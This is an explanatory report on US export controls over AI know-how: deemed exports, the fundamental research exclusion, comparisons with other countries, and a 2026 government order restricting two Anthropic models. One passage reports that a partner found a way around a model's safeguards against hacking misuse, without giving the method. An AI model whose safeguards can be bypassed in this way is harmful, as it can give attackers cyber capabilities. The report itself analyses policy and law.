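# Deemed exports and the transfer of AI know-how to foreign researchers

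## When sharing knowledge counts as an export

Export controls are laws that limit which goods and know-how may go abroad, to which countries and for what purposes. In the United States, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover most dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the EAR. The regulations apply to machines, materials and chips, and also to the knowledge of how to make them. An engineer can pass on that knowledge without shipping any goods, by sending an email, opening a shared folder or talking at a whiteboard. Specialists call this intangible technology transfer.

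If an engineer in California explains a controlled process to a Chinese colleague at the next desk, the EAR treat the conversation as an export to China, known as a deemed export. The rule matters for AI because American universities and companies do so much of their AI work with foreign nationals. In June 2026 a government order barred foreign employees of the AI company Anthropic from accessing two of its own models.

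BIS's *Part 734*, the portion of the EAR that fixes their scope, defines a deemed export as the release or other transfer of technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States. The terms are narrower than they look. Section 772.1 limits "technology" to information necessary for the development, production, use, operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul or refurbishing of an item. The price of a chip is information but not technology, and apart from some anti-boycott rules the EAR leave it alone. Source code is a program as a programmer writes it, while object code is the same program after a compiler has turned it into machine instructions. The definition omits object code. A company can therefore let a foreign employee run a controlled program without making a deemed export, but letting the same employee read the source would be one. (Encryption software has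 its own rule, under which a handover inside the country counts only if the recipient is an embassy or affiliate of a foreign country.)

An individual is a foreign person if they are not a US citizen, a permanent resident or a protected person such as a refugee. The deemed export rule therefore does not cover a Chinese-born researcher with a green card. BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* list tourists, students, airline personnel and diplomats among the people it does cover.

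### The four questions

Whether a conversation needs a licence depends on four questions, taken in order: is the information subject to the EAR, is it on the control list or named in a BIS letter, has anyone released it, and is a licence required for this person's country? If any answer is no, a licence is nearly always unnecessary. The main exception is a separate set of rules on dangerous end uses and blacklisted recipients, which can require a licence even for unlisted items.

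Nearly everything in the United States is subject to the EAR unless an exclusion applies, so the first step is to check the exclusions. They cover published information, information arising from fundamental research (roughly, research intended for publication), information a teacher releases in a catalogue course or its teaching laboratory, and the contents of published patents. Other know-how is excluded because another agency has exclusive control over it. The State Department controls know-how about weapons, and the Energy Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission control much nuclear technology.

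The second step is to check the Commerce Control List, which gives each controlled item an export control classification number (ECCN). In 3E001, the 3 stands for electronics and the E for technology. Many technology entries are also subject to a General Technology Note, which limits the control to know-how "required" for a listed item, meaning the portion peculiarly responsible for reaching the controlled performance. Items that are subject to the EAR but not on the list are labelled EAR99 and seldom need a licence. BIS can also bypass the list by sending a company an is-informed letter, which requires a licence for specified exports without any public rule, so outsiders cannot learn of the requirement by reading the regulations.

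The third step is release. Under section 734.15, a foreign person's inspection of an item counts as a release only if it reveals technology or source code, so walking a visitor past a sealed machine is probably not one. Spoken and written exchanges of technology or source code also count. *Deemed Exports*, Stony Brook University's guide for its researchers, gives everyday laboratory examples: demonstrating equipment in a way that reveals how it works, training someone on it, or giving electronic access to technical files. Hiring a foreign researcher is not a release. Giving someone a password can require a licence if the giver knows that an unauthorised release will follow. BIS does not treat access to an encrypted file as a release if the encryption is end-to-end and meets a recognised federal standard or its equivalent, and nobody deliberately stores the file in a country under a US arms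 embargo.

The last step under the EAR depends on the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If someone has more than one, the status obtained last governs as a general policy, BIS explains in another of its *Deemed Exports FAQs*. Birthplace does not matter, so an engineer who was born in Shanghai and later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. A Canadian who later took permanent residency in China would count as Chinese. This is a fairly crude measure of where knowledge might end up, because it leaves out family ties, past employers and plans to move, but an employer can check it from documents.

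Weapons know-how follows a stricter rule. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover items on the US Munitions List and related "technical data". Under the ITAR text reproduced by the regulations website CustomsMobile, a release counts as an export to every country where the recipient has ever held citizenship or currently holds permanent residency. Boston College's *Key Definitions* compares the two tests. The Shanghai-born Canadian engineer counts as Canadian under the EAR, but as both Canadian and Chinese under the ITAR if the engineer ever held a Chinese passport.

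### An AI chip design and two listeners

Suppose a chip company in Texas invites two people to a design review. One is a doctoral student, a Chinese citizen on a student visa, and the other is an engineer whose only citizenship is Canadian. An employee shows them unpublished design documents for a leading AI chip on a screen and explains the designs.

The documents are subject to the EAR because they are in the United States, they concern the development of an item, and the company does not intend to publish them. A top-end AI chip of this kind falls under ECCN 3A090.a. The technology for developing or producing it falls under 3E001, according to the control list in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. The slides and the talk are both releases, which leaves the question of country.

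eCFR's *§ 742.6 Regional stability*, in the version of June 2026, required a licence to send this technology to any destination in the world. The next paragraph but one then removed deemed exports from the requirement. Neither the student nor the engineer needed a licence on this ground. The only other control on 3E001 technology for such a chip is an anti-terrorism one, which applies to neither China nor Canada. If the student had emailed the same slides to a friend in Beijing, that would have been an ordinary export to China, and it would have needed a licence.

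BIS has since rewritten part of that section. Its interim final rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, rescinded the worldwide requirement, which came from a January 2025 regulation that BIS had never enforced. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), licence requirements again apply to three groups of countries of concern, including China, and now also cover Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but no longer Canada. The deemed-export exemption probably survives, because it predates the rescinded regulation and ending it is not among the four changes listed in the rule's opening summary.

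The exemption for the technology that the chip controls exist to protect took effect on 7 October 2022. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Can Better Minimize Risk of Unauthorized Releases to China, Report Says*, a trade-law firm's summary of an audit by the Commerce Department's inspector general, gives the agencies' two reasons. Licensing could impair the innovation and technological lead of American companies, and those companies already have strong motives to guard their secrets, since a leak could ruin them or bring prosecution. The inspector general criticised BIS for having no programme to check whether companies' internal controls worked, and for declining an earlier recommendation to draw up a plan for reducing the risk, but did not object to the exemption itself. The criticism seems fair, because the second reason is a claim about how companies behave, and BIS was relying on it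 without testing it. BIS reopened the question in October 2023, when it invited comments on how the chip controls should apply to deemed exports, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. The exemption was still in place in June 2026.

The exemption applies only to particular list entries, so small changes in what the employee shows can determine whether a licence is needed. Some know-how about a chip's processor cores is not specific enough to the controlled chip to fall under 3E001, but may fall under 3E002. That entry covers know-how about cores with a 32-bit or wider arithmetic unit and certain features for doing many calculations at once. It is subject to a national-security control, NS Column 1, which applies to every country except Canada, and the exemption in section 742.6 does not cover that control. The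 student would now need a licence, but the engineer would not. One of the EAR's standing licence exceptions is available for 3E002 technology, but not for China.

The meeting might also move from design to manufacturing. ECCN 3E905 covers process technology for making gate-all-around transistors, the structure used in the most advanced chips, including the recipes for individual production steps. It expressly excludes chip layouts. Section 742.6 also exempts deemed exports of this technology, except to people whose most recent citizenship or permanent residency is in certain countries of concern, including China. So the Canadian may again listen, but the student may not unless a separate general authorisation from BIS applies. A company that wants to include both in the project therefore has to classify its documents almost file by file. An error either results in a violation or keeps a colleague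 out of a meeting for no legal reason.

### Applying for a licence

Many employers first encounter the deemed-export rule on Form I-129, the immigration form they use to petition for several kinds of work visa. The form includes a deemed-export certification, according to the *Deemed Export* page of the New Mexico Consortium, a research organisation. The employer must state whether it needs a licence to release technology to the person it wants to hire.

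An organization that needs a license applies to BIS online and attaches a letter of explanation. For technology, part 748 of the EAR requires the letter to identify all the parties, where they will use the technology, its type and form, the intended use, and the limits of what the applicant will transfer. The letter must also address whether comparable technology is available abroad. Some items require further data. An application that includes computers, for example, must give a measure of their processing speed, according to the copy of the rules on CustomsMobile. BIS's *Deemed exports* page refers applicants to separate guidelines for deemed exports. These mostly cover the individual's citizenship and visa status, education, work history, and the job that makes access necessary. Applicants also describe how they will keep the person away from other controlled material, usually in a technology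 control plan.

BIS may then refer the application to other agencies. CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey of technology exporters by a Washington think tank, describes what happens next. The other agencies have 30 days to make a recommendation. If they disagree, the case goes to an Operating Committee and, if necessary, to an Advisory Committee on Export Policy. The count of days pauses only in a few circumstances, such as when BIS is waiting for the applicant to answer a question. The statutory benchmark for the whole process is 90 days.

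It is hard to tell how this works for deemed exports in particular. The latest deemed-export figures in BIS's 2024 online list of licensing statistics covered 2018 to 2022, and its *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 does not count deemed exports separately, so there is no current official breakdown by nationality or of refusals. Figures for all licences are a rough substitute. BIS processed about 30,500 applications in 2025 and took 62 days on average, compared with 60 days in 2024. In fiscal 2023, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, it processed nearly 38,000, approved 85% of them and took 38 days.

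BIS presents the 62 days as well within the benchmark, despite a 43-day government shutdown. In a July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), senators instead compare the figure with 2023 and point out that the Commerce Department has lost about a fifth of its staff. Both readings are accurate, but the comparison with 2023 is more informative because the slowdown had already happened by 2024.

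A Chinese researcher probably faces a longer wait and a lower chance of approval than the averages suggest. Under Secretary Alan Estevez, who then ran BIS, told Congress that applications involving China took about 77 days in fiscal 2022, compared with about 40 days overall. Shepardson, reporting the testimony for Reuters, gave an approval rate of 69.9%, with BIS refusing the rest or returning them without action. These figures include shipments of goods, so they don't show how applications for students or employees fare. Still, it is reasonable to plan for a real chance of refusal and a wait of two or three months, which is a long time in a doctoral project or the first year of a job.

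### How other countries draw the line

In Europe, whether sharing knowledge counts as an export depends mainly on whether it crosses a border. Under the European Union's 2021 dual-use regulation, emailing listed technology out of the EU's customs territory is an export, and so is making it available online to someone outside, but explaining it to a Chinese colleague in Munich is not. The regulation also has a narrow provision based on end use. Technical assistance to a visitor who lives outside the EU can require authorisation if it concerns a listed item and the provider knows, or the authorities have warned, that the item is intended for a weapon of mass destruction or a military use in an embargoed country. Britain's Export Control Order 2008 is similar, requiring licences for transfers inside the country only where there is a link to weapons of mass destruction abroad. Britain considers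 nationality at the visa stage, through its Academic Technology Approval Scheme, which vets students and researchers from most countries before they start work in sensitive subjects.

In Japan and Australia, the controls depend on who receives the technology. Japan's Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act controls the provision of listed technology to non-residents. For a long time, foreign students became residents after six months in Japan, or as soon as they took a job there. Since the trade ministry tightened the rules in May 2022, a resident counts as a non-resident if a foreign government or organisation has strong influence over them, for example through an employment contract or a large share of their income. The test is based on a person's obligations rather than their nationality, so it applies to Japanese citizens too. Australia has come closest to the American model. Amendments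 to its Defence Trade Controls Act that took effect in September 2024 require a permit to supply listed technology to a foreign person inside Australia, with an exemption for citizens and permanent residents of specified friendly countries.

On 16 October 2026, China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, as AsiaOne (2026) reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not foreign users' access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases, much as the EAR exempts published information, and would simplify licensing for exports of open-source technology. Until a final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register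 in advance, according to ChinaTalk (2026) in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*. It is less clear whether a conversation inside China could count as an export. China's Export Control Law of 2020 covers Chinese citizens and organisations providing controlled items to foreign individuals, without specifying where the foreigner has to be. If that provision applied to the 23 technologies, a Chinese engineer briefing an American colleague in Shanghai could be in much the same position as the company in Texas.

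## The exclusion for fundamental research and the universities' case

Most university research needs no export license because section 734.8 of the EAR excludes it from the regulations. On an excluded project, a Chinese doctoral student can learn everything an American student learns, even if the subject appears on the control list. But the exclusion has conditions, and a university can lose it by signing a contract that violates them.

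### What section 734.8 covers

Paragraph (c) defines fundamental research as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly, provided that the researchers have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national-security reasons (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). The research need not be basic or take place at a university.

Paragraph (a) excludes technology and software that arise during fundamental research or result from it, if the researchers intend to publish them. The words "arises during" matter because much of a research group's knowledge is unpublished at any moment. BIS tells researchers that work intended for publication qualifies even if no journal accepts it. Section 734.7 also protects the manuscript, which counts as published once the author submits it to co-authors, reviewers or the organisers of an open conference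 with the aim of making it public.

Under paragraph (b), research counts as intended for publication only if the researchers are free to publish it without restriction. They may still accept a review to protect patent rights if it delays publication only temporarily, and a sponsor may check that a draft does not disclose confidential information the sponsor supplied. Federal agencies and federally funded research centres may also clear their own scientists' papers. If researchers accept other limits on publication, they lose the exclusion until those limits expire or the sponsor removes them.

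A government agency that funds research may reserve the right to block a paper or may limit the participation of foreigners. The results then qualify for the exclusion only once the researchers have satisfied those controls and are free to publish. A general reminder in the grant that export laws exist does not disqualify them. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory gives its staff a simple version of the test: they must accept neither a sponsor's right to approve publications nor citizenship limits on who may join the team. A university that agrees to keep Chinese students off a project to satisfy a cautious sponsor may therefore bring the project under the EAR.

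The notes to paragraph (a) set two more limits. Controlled technology released to researchers so they can do the work stays controlled. Once a researcher, institution or company decides to keep a result secret, that result becomes subject to the EAR.

### Four AI projects

Suppose a university group trains a small language model on a grant with no publication limits and plans to release a paper and the code. One member is a postdoctoral researcher from China. Anything the group develops and intends to publish is outside the EAR, including half-finished code and discussion at weekly meetings. If the group decides halfway through to keep its best training method for a start-up instead of publishing it, the exclusion no longer covers that method. Explaining later improvements to the postdoc could then be a deemed export.

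If a corporate sponsor's contract lets it veto publication, a research group loses the fundamental research exclusion from the start, even if the sponsor never uses the veto. The exclusion would probably survive a clause giving the sponsor sixty days to file patents and remove its own confidential data. A group that loses the exclusion needs a licence only if the control list covers its technology, and the list omits most general methods for training AI models.

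In a third project, a student borrows a company's confidential training code under a non-disclosure agreement, runs an experiment and plans to publish the findings. The findings can qualify for the exclusion, but the code cannot, because it did not arise from the research and the company does not intend to publish it. If the code contains listed technology and the student is Chinese, the company may need a licence before sharing it. A university can easily miss this if it thinks of the project as fundamental research and does not check what came in from outside.

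The last case is a company laboratory that publishes some results and keeps others secret. Its employees can use the exclusion for work they are free to publish, but not for secret work such as an unreleased training recipe or the two Anthropic models in the June 2026 order. Work is harder to classify before the company has decided whether to publish it. Many companies require a manager's approval for every paper, and paragraph (b) does not list general corporate review among the permitted kinds of review. Until approval comes, it is safer to assume that the work is subject to the EAR. An earlier version of section 734.8, which BIS replaced in 2016, was more explicit: corporate research qualified only when, and to the extent that, the researchers were free to publish it.

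### The 1985 directive

The exclusion follows National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which President Reagan issued in September 1985. Officials had worried for years that the Soviet Union was gathering American technology through open science, but a National Academy of Sciences panel concluded in 1982 that universities accounted for very little of the damaging loss. The directive said that if the government needed to restrict federally funded fundamental research, it should classify it, and that it should otherwise leave both the conduct and the reporting of the research unrestricted.

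The directive makes an exception for restrictions "provided in applicable U.S. Statutes". Universities complained that requiring licences for foreign researchers contradicted the directive, but BIS replied in the Federal Register (2006) that the export-control statutes were applicable statutes. It said that the results of research are unrestricted, but that conducting the research may require a licence if it involves releasing controlled technology. The wording supports BIS's reading. Under that reading, however, the directive offers little legal protection against a new export rule, so its main value to universities is political.

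No president has revoked NSDD-189, and the Defense Department reaffirmed its commitment to it in 2025, according to the Council on Governmental Relations (COGR), an association of research universities. But the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) describes the directive's premise, that open research is an advantage rather than a weakness, as "under pressure". Revoking the directive would not by itself change section 734.8, which BIS would have to amend separately. BIS could do so quickly because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts it from the usual duty to consult the public first.

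### Country of birth

Universities make two main arguments for the exclusion. The first is that foreign researchers do a great deal of American science and would go elsewhere if the rules made them unwelcome. The second is that there is little point in hiding results from a colleague who will be able to read them in a journal. Both arguments were seriously tested in the mid-2000s.

In March 2004 the Commerce Department's inspector general concluded that the deemed-export rule could let people from countries of concern reach controlled technology. One proposed remedy was to judge people by country of birth instead of citizenship or permanent residency. Commerce officials were concerned that tens of thousands of people born in China had become Canadian citizens and so faced few restrictions, according to Physics Today's *Proposed export restrictions withdrawn*. The inspector general also wanted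 to change "and" to "or" in the EAR's definition of "use" of equipment, which was operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing. A student who only learned to operate a controlled instrument might then have needed a licence. The inspector general also wanted BIS to revise its guidance on prepublication review and on graduate students in laboratories.

BIS asked for comments in March 2005 and received 311, from 88 academic institutions, 22 companies, 25 trade associations, three members of Congress and others. Almost all opposed the birthplace test. The National Foreign Trade Council, a business group, led more than 100 companies, associations and universities in opposing it, according to NFTC (2005). Commenters called the test unfair and warned that employers who applied it might break anti-discrimination laws at home and abroad. They also pointed out that the inspector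 general had found no case of anyone illegally passing controlled "use" technology to a foreigner in a federal laboratory, a university or a company.

BIS withdrew the proposals on 31 May 2006. It reasoned that people declare an allegiance when they take a new citizenship but don't choose where they are born. On equipment, it explained that a person generally needs all six kinds of knowledge to copy or improve a machine, so requiring a licence to share knowledge of operation alone would add paperwork without a matching security benefit.

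The universities had not proved much either. BIS noted that commenters often gave the number of foreigners in their organisations but generally not the number of items with controlled "use" technology. Without the second number, nobody could estimate how many new licences the change would require. The universities won largely because the inspector general was proposing the change and had not shown that it would prevent any harm.

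BIS also set up a Deemed Export Advisory Committee to review the whole policy. In December 2007 the committee recommended controlling fewer technologies but considering more of a person's history, including birthplace, past residence and activities. BIS kept the citizenship test.

### AI as an emerging technology

The Export Control Reform Act also required the government to identify and control emerging technologies essential to national security. That November, BIS's *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018) invited comments on 14 broad fields. It listed eleven examples under AI, including neural networks, computer vision, machine translation and AI chips. Controls on all eleven would have covered much of an ordinary computer science department's subject matter.

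BIS promised not to extend its authority over fundamental research. Universities still had reason to worry, because the exclusion would not have covered a company's confidential code or a project whose sponsor could block publication. In COGR's *Comment on Advance Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2019), five associations welcomed the promise and asked BIS to control only specific technologies. They opposed controlling a technology if other countries were already developing it, if a control would not keep it from countries of concern, or if a control would harm American research on it.

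Hardly any AI method would have met that standard. The associations acknowledged that it might seem high, but said it summarized what Congress had written. The statute requires officials only to *consider* foreign development, the effect on American research and whether a control would work, but under the associations' standard any one of these could have ruled out a control.

Jason Matheny, then director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, also opposed broad controls on AI, but for more practical reasons. Matheny (2019) argued that software is easy to steal and that "AI" is so hard to define in law that careful researchers would share too little and reckless ones would exploit the ambiguity. He also expected limits on who could work on AI to make American laboratories less attractive and drive talented people to competitors. He made an exception for narrow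 controls on tools that authoritarian governments could use for censorship and mass surveillance.

BIS left general AI research alone and did not impose the broad controls that the universities had feared. In January 2020 it controlled one narrow kind of AI software, for training neural networks to analyse geospatial imagery. Its larger intervention, in October 2022, covered advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Matheny had favoured controls on the equipment but opposed them on the chips, so the government followed only part of the advice it received.

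### Proposals to narrow the exclusion

The case against the universities has come mainly from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2023), which found in a December 2023 report that China exploits the openness of American research to take intellectual property and transfer technology. The committee proposed a ban on research with Chinese entities involved in military work, Taylor (2023) reported. It also wanted research institutions to obtain an export licence before using certain controlled items in work with any "foreign adversary entity". The Computing Research Association (2024), which represents computer scientists, replied that much of this was already covered. In September 2024, the committee and the House education committee called for a ban on all research collaboration with the "highest risk entities", including those affiliated with the Chinese military, according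 to Export Compliance Daily's *House Panels Call for More Guardrails on Research With China* (2024).

A September 2025 report, described in The Independent's *Pentagon-funded research at colleges has aided the Chinese military* (2025), found that over two years the Pentagon had funded hundreds of projects involving Chinese universities and institutes linked to the defence industry, many of them on American blacklists. *From Ph.D. to PLA*, published the same month by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, examined six universities. At one of them, federal grants or contracts paid 402 Chinese graduate students, 205 of whom were in engineering.

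These numbers show a lot of contact, but not how much China learned that it could not have read in the published papers. The committee's better argument is about what happens before publication. Collaborators see raw data, early prototypes and unpatented discoveries, and they learn which approaches look promising. In a fast-moving field, seeing something months early can be valuable, and some laboratory skill never appears in a paper. This weakens the universities' claim that the results will be public anyway. The exclusion covers unpublished work in progress, so it protects the exchanges that worry the committee.

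Yet none of the committee's recommendations in *From Ph.D. to PLA* would rewrite section 734.8. The committee instead proposed visa refusals for people from Chinese defence universities, limits on enrolment in sensitive graduate courses, and a ban on Chinese nationals working in government-supported laboratories. This choice makes sense for AI, because removing the exclusion would have little effect on methods that are not on the control list, whereas a visa or funding rule applies whether or not a method is listed.

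Congress has mostly used funding to limit research collaboration. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025 bars Defense Department money for universities that do fundamental research with institutions on a Pentagon list of problematic foreign entities, and the 2026 act extends the limits, according to the Association of American Universities (AAU). The House version of the 2026 act included a broader measure, the SAFE Research Act, which would have denied federal science funding to many researchers who collaborated with Chinese institutions, but negotiators dropped it from the final text. *US-funded researchers barred from working with blacklisted Chinese entities from 2027* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that the National Science Foundation announced its own ban in July 2026. The agency will prohibit researchers from using its money to work with organisations on the government's restricted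 lists, and plans to start in fiscal 2027, which begins in October 2026.

These measures depend mainly on the partner institution. A Chinese student in Illinois can still work on an open project unless it involves a listed partner. This test is narrower than one based on nationality and probably better targeted, although a student's ties to a military university can be as relevant as a formal partnership.

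The universities' replies in 2025 and 2026 have addressed a wider set of pressures. AAU argues that research cuts, the government's crackdown on universities and proposals to deter foreign talent have already set off a brain drain. Even if that is right, it is little evidence about deemed exports, because cuts and visa policy could produce the same loss without any change to section 734.8. AAU and four other groups made a more specific request about a proposed contracting rule on sensitive but unclassified government information, asking for consistent exclusions for fundamental research. The request is relevant to deemed exports because a contract that limits who may see results can also end the EAR exclusion.

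The Federation of American Scientists objects on different grounds. It argues that current policy concentrates on university staff and partnerships when it should concentrate on risky technologies and on companies, which produce most sensitive technology. This argument is persuasive for AI, where companies hold most of the secrets about training the strongest models, but less persuasive as a defence of every university partnership. The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign told the committee in July 2025 that it would end its joint engineering institute with Zhejiang University. According to the committee, Zhejiang runs defence laboratories and has done cybersecurity research for China's intelligence ministry.

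### Restricting the research itself

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards AI far smarter than humans as a threat to human survival, proposed restricting research for a different reason. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), drafts a treaty, to be led by the United States and China, that would cap the computing power used to train AI. Better algorithms could make this cap useless, so Article VIII would also restrict research that significantly improves general-purpose AI or makes it much cheaper to train. Countries would have to prevent the prohibited part of this research and could not assist it by funding, teaching or publishing.

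Scher and colleagues list deemed exports among the American legal frameworks that could help to contain the research their proposed treaty would restrict. The precedent is fairly weak. American law already requires permission for some technical conversations inside the country, but whether a deemed export needs a licence depends on the listener's nationality, and the treaty would also apply to an American explaining a method to another American. The EAR also do not cover published work, while Scher and colleagues suggest that domestic restrictions could start with publication and funding. In practice the United States would have to abandon the policy of NSDD-189 for this part of AI, or classify the research.

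Universities usually defend openness on the grounds that it keeps America ahead. That argument does not answer this proposal, which lists the loss of the American lead among the treaty's acceptable drawbacks, along with giving up some beneficial AI, some added risk of authoritarian control, and possible leaks through inspections. Someone who rejects the treaty has to dispute the danger itself, or argue that the restrictions would fail or that their drawbacks would be too great.

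Matheny's objection that AI methods are hard to define and easy to pass on applies more strongly to enforcing a worldwide ban than to enforcing a licensing rule. Scher and colleagues reply that the number of people to watch is manageable, with roughly 5,000 technical staff at the leading companies and perhaps hundreds critical to frontier work. But they also estimate that top AI conferences draw about 70,000 people and that millions have basic technical knowledge of AI. Watching only the leading companies would therefore miss most people who could contribute a useful idea.

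There is also a constitutional problem in the United States. A close precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which certain nuclear information is secret from the moment anyone creates it, even a private citizen. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether such secrecy violates the First Amendment, and the question remains open.

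## Which AI know-how is controlled inside companies

The secret training methods of AI companies are subject to the EAR, but the control list has no general entry for them. Suppose an engineer at an American AI company tells a colleague, a Chinese citizen on a work visa, how the company chose the data for its next model and how it rewards the model for good answers during training. This information would be very valuable to rivals, but it is EAR99 technology, so the conversation normally needs no licence.

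Chip technology is on the list, but spreading a training run over thousands of finished chips is not developing or producing a chip. An AI company that designs its own chips may therefore have to keep the Chinese engineer out of a meeting about processor cores, but could let the same person help plan the training run.

When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first tried to control general-purpose AI models directly, in January 2025, it chose to control model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, rather than training methods. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that basic architectures and supporting code are often public, or a rival can reverse-engineer them more easily than it can train new weights. This reason is less convincing for a secret training method that would let the rival train its own weights more cheaply. But such a method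 is also harder to regulate than weights, because it may be a few sentences that an engineer remembers, while weights are a file and a company can count the operations used to train them.

### Three ways of treating foreign staff

When BIS controls a new technology, some of the people already working on it are foreign. In September 2024 it added quantum computers and several other advanced technologies to the control list. For much of the quantum know-how it also issued a general licence, which employers can use without applying. It lets them keep sharing the technology with foreign staff, including people from countries of concern, if they report to BIS every year. The work continues and the government learns who has access, though a yearly report may arrive long after an employee has learned the technology.

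The January 2025 rule created ECCN 4E091 for the weights of closed models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, a scale that the largest models were only just reaching. The rule required a licence to export these weights anywhere in the world, and BIS would start from a presumption of denial, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). It did not cover weights that a developer had already released openly. Companies based in the United States or 18 favoured countries got easier terms, and the rule exempted their permanent regular employees. A Chinese engineer on the permanent staff of an American laboratory could have kept working with the weights.

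That exemption is hard to reconcile with BIS's main worry that a thief could copy weights and immediately send them anywhere. Employees with file access are among the people best placed to do that. BIS was in effect relying on employers to watch their own staff, as it had for chip designers since 2022.

By contrast, the Commerce Department's June 2026 letter to Anthropic at first exempted no foreign employees. By then the 2025 rule had an unusual legal status. It had taken effect on 13 January 2025, but companies did not have to comply until 15 May. On 13 May, Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to repeal it. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether the announcement was itself a rule.

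*U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a GAO decision of 12 May 2026, found that Commerce should have submitted its blanket instruction not to enforce the 2025 rule to Congress, which could then have voted to disapprove the instruction. Commerce had argued that it was only telling the public how it would use its discretion, but GAO concluded that the instruction was a final decision on enforcement policy. GAO did not treat the planned repeal of the rule as final, and it noted that the rule remained legally in effect. The decision did not oblige BIS to enforce anything, so companies were still subject to a control on model weights that BIS had promised not to enforce.

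On 19 November 2026, BIS formally repealed most of the 2025 framework, including ECCN 4E091, through its rule on remote access to advanced chips, as Morrison Foerster confirms. Model weights now have no entry of their own on the export control list.

The rest of the November rule concerns computing power. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre in any country if the sender knows that the centre will supply a large amount of computing to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. BIS was targeting customers such as a Chinese company that rents servers in Malaysia. The test does not apply to a Chinese citizen employed by an American company, because it depends on where the customer is based rather than the nationality of its staff.

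### The Anthropic letters

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary cooperation between the government and AI developers on the release of powerful models. Ten days later, Anthropic received an is-informed letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could access the company's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, confirmed that the licence requirement covered its own foreign employees.

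Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models for every customer, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

According to Anthropic, the letter gave no details of the security concern. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, an analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, Rozenshtein (2026) reconstructed the government's case from statements by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. A trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had shown officials a way around Fable's safeguards against misuse for hacking. Sacks described the result as close to a working cyber weapon. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks described export control as a last resort.

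Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and had turned up a few minor software flaws that were already known. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any bypass. The company argued that no developer can yet make a model perfectly resistant to bypasses, so the same standard would stop nearly every new release in the industry. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but said this should happen through a transparent process set out in statute.

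The two accounts differ on the technical question of how dangerous the bypass was, but not really on foreign employees, since neither side alleged that an employee had done anything wrong. If the danger was that outsiders could get past the safeguards, barring the company's own researchers did nothing to reduce it. Rozenshtein points out that the bar might even have excluded people needed for the repair.

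Commerce partly reversed course on 26 June. A second letter exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, along with certain trusted partners and their foreign employees, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic announced that the government had approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not mention exemptions for Fable 5, so for a few days Anthropic's foreign staff could use Mythos 5, which the company reserved for selected partners, but formally still could not use Fable 5, which it had sold to the public.

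On the same day, another AI developer limited a new release to a small group of partners at the government's request. Officials could evidently get a similar result by asking, at least from a willing company, without dividing its staff by citizenship.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) reported the next day in *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* that Anthropic was about to restore access. The ban on its foreign employees had lasted two weeks for Mythos 5 and eighteen days for Fable 5.

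### Whether using a model counts as a release

The episode left open whether letting a foreign person use a model counts as a release, which matters to every AI company with foreign staff. A person who types a question into Fable 5 gets an answer, while the weights and source code stay on Anthropic's servers. On the ordinary reading, this is not a release because it reveals no technology or source code.

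BIS had taken much the same view for years. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it treated remote use of software on someone else's server as outside the export rules if the user received no controlled technology or source code. The user also had to be unable to download the program, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The opinions were still on BIS's website when Commerce wrote to Anthropic.

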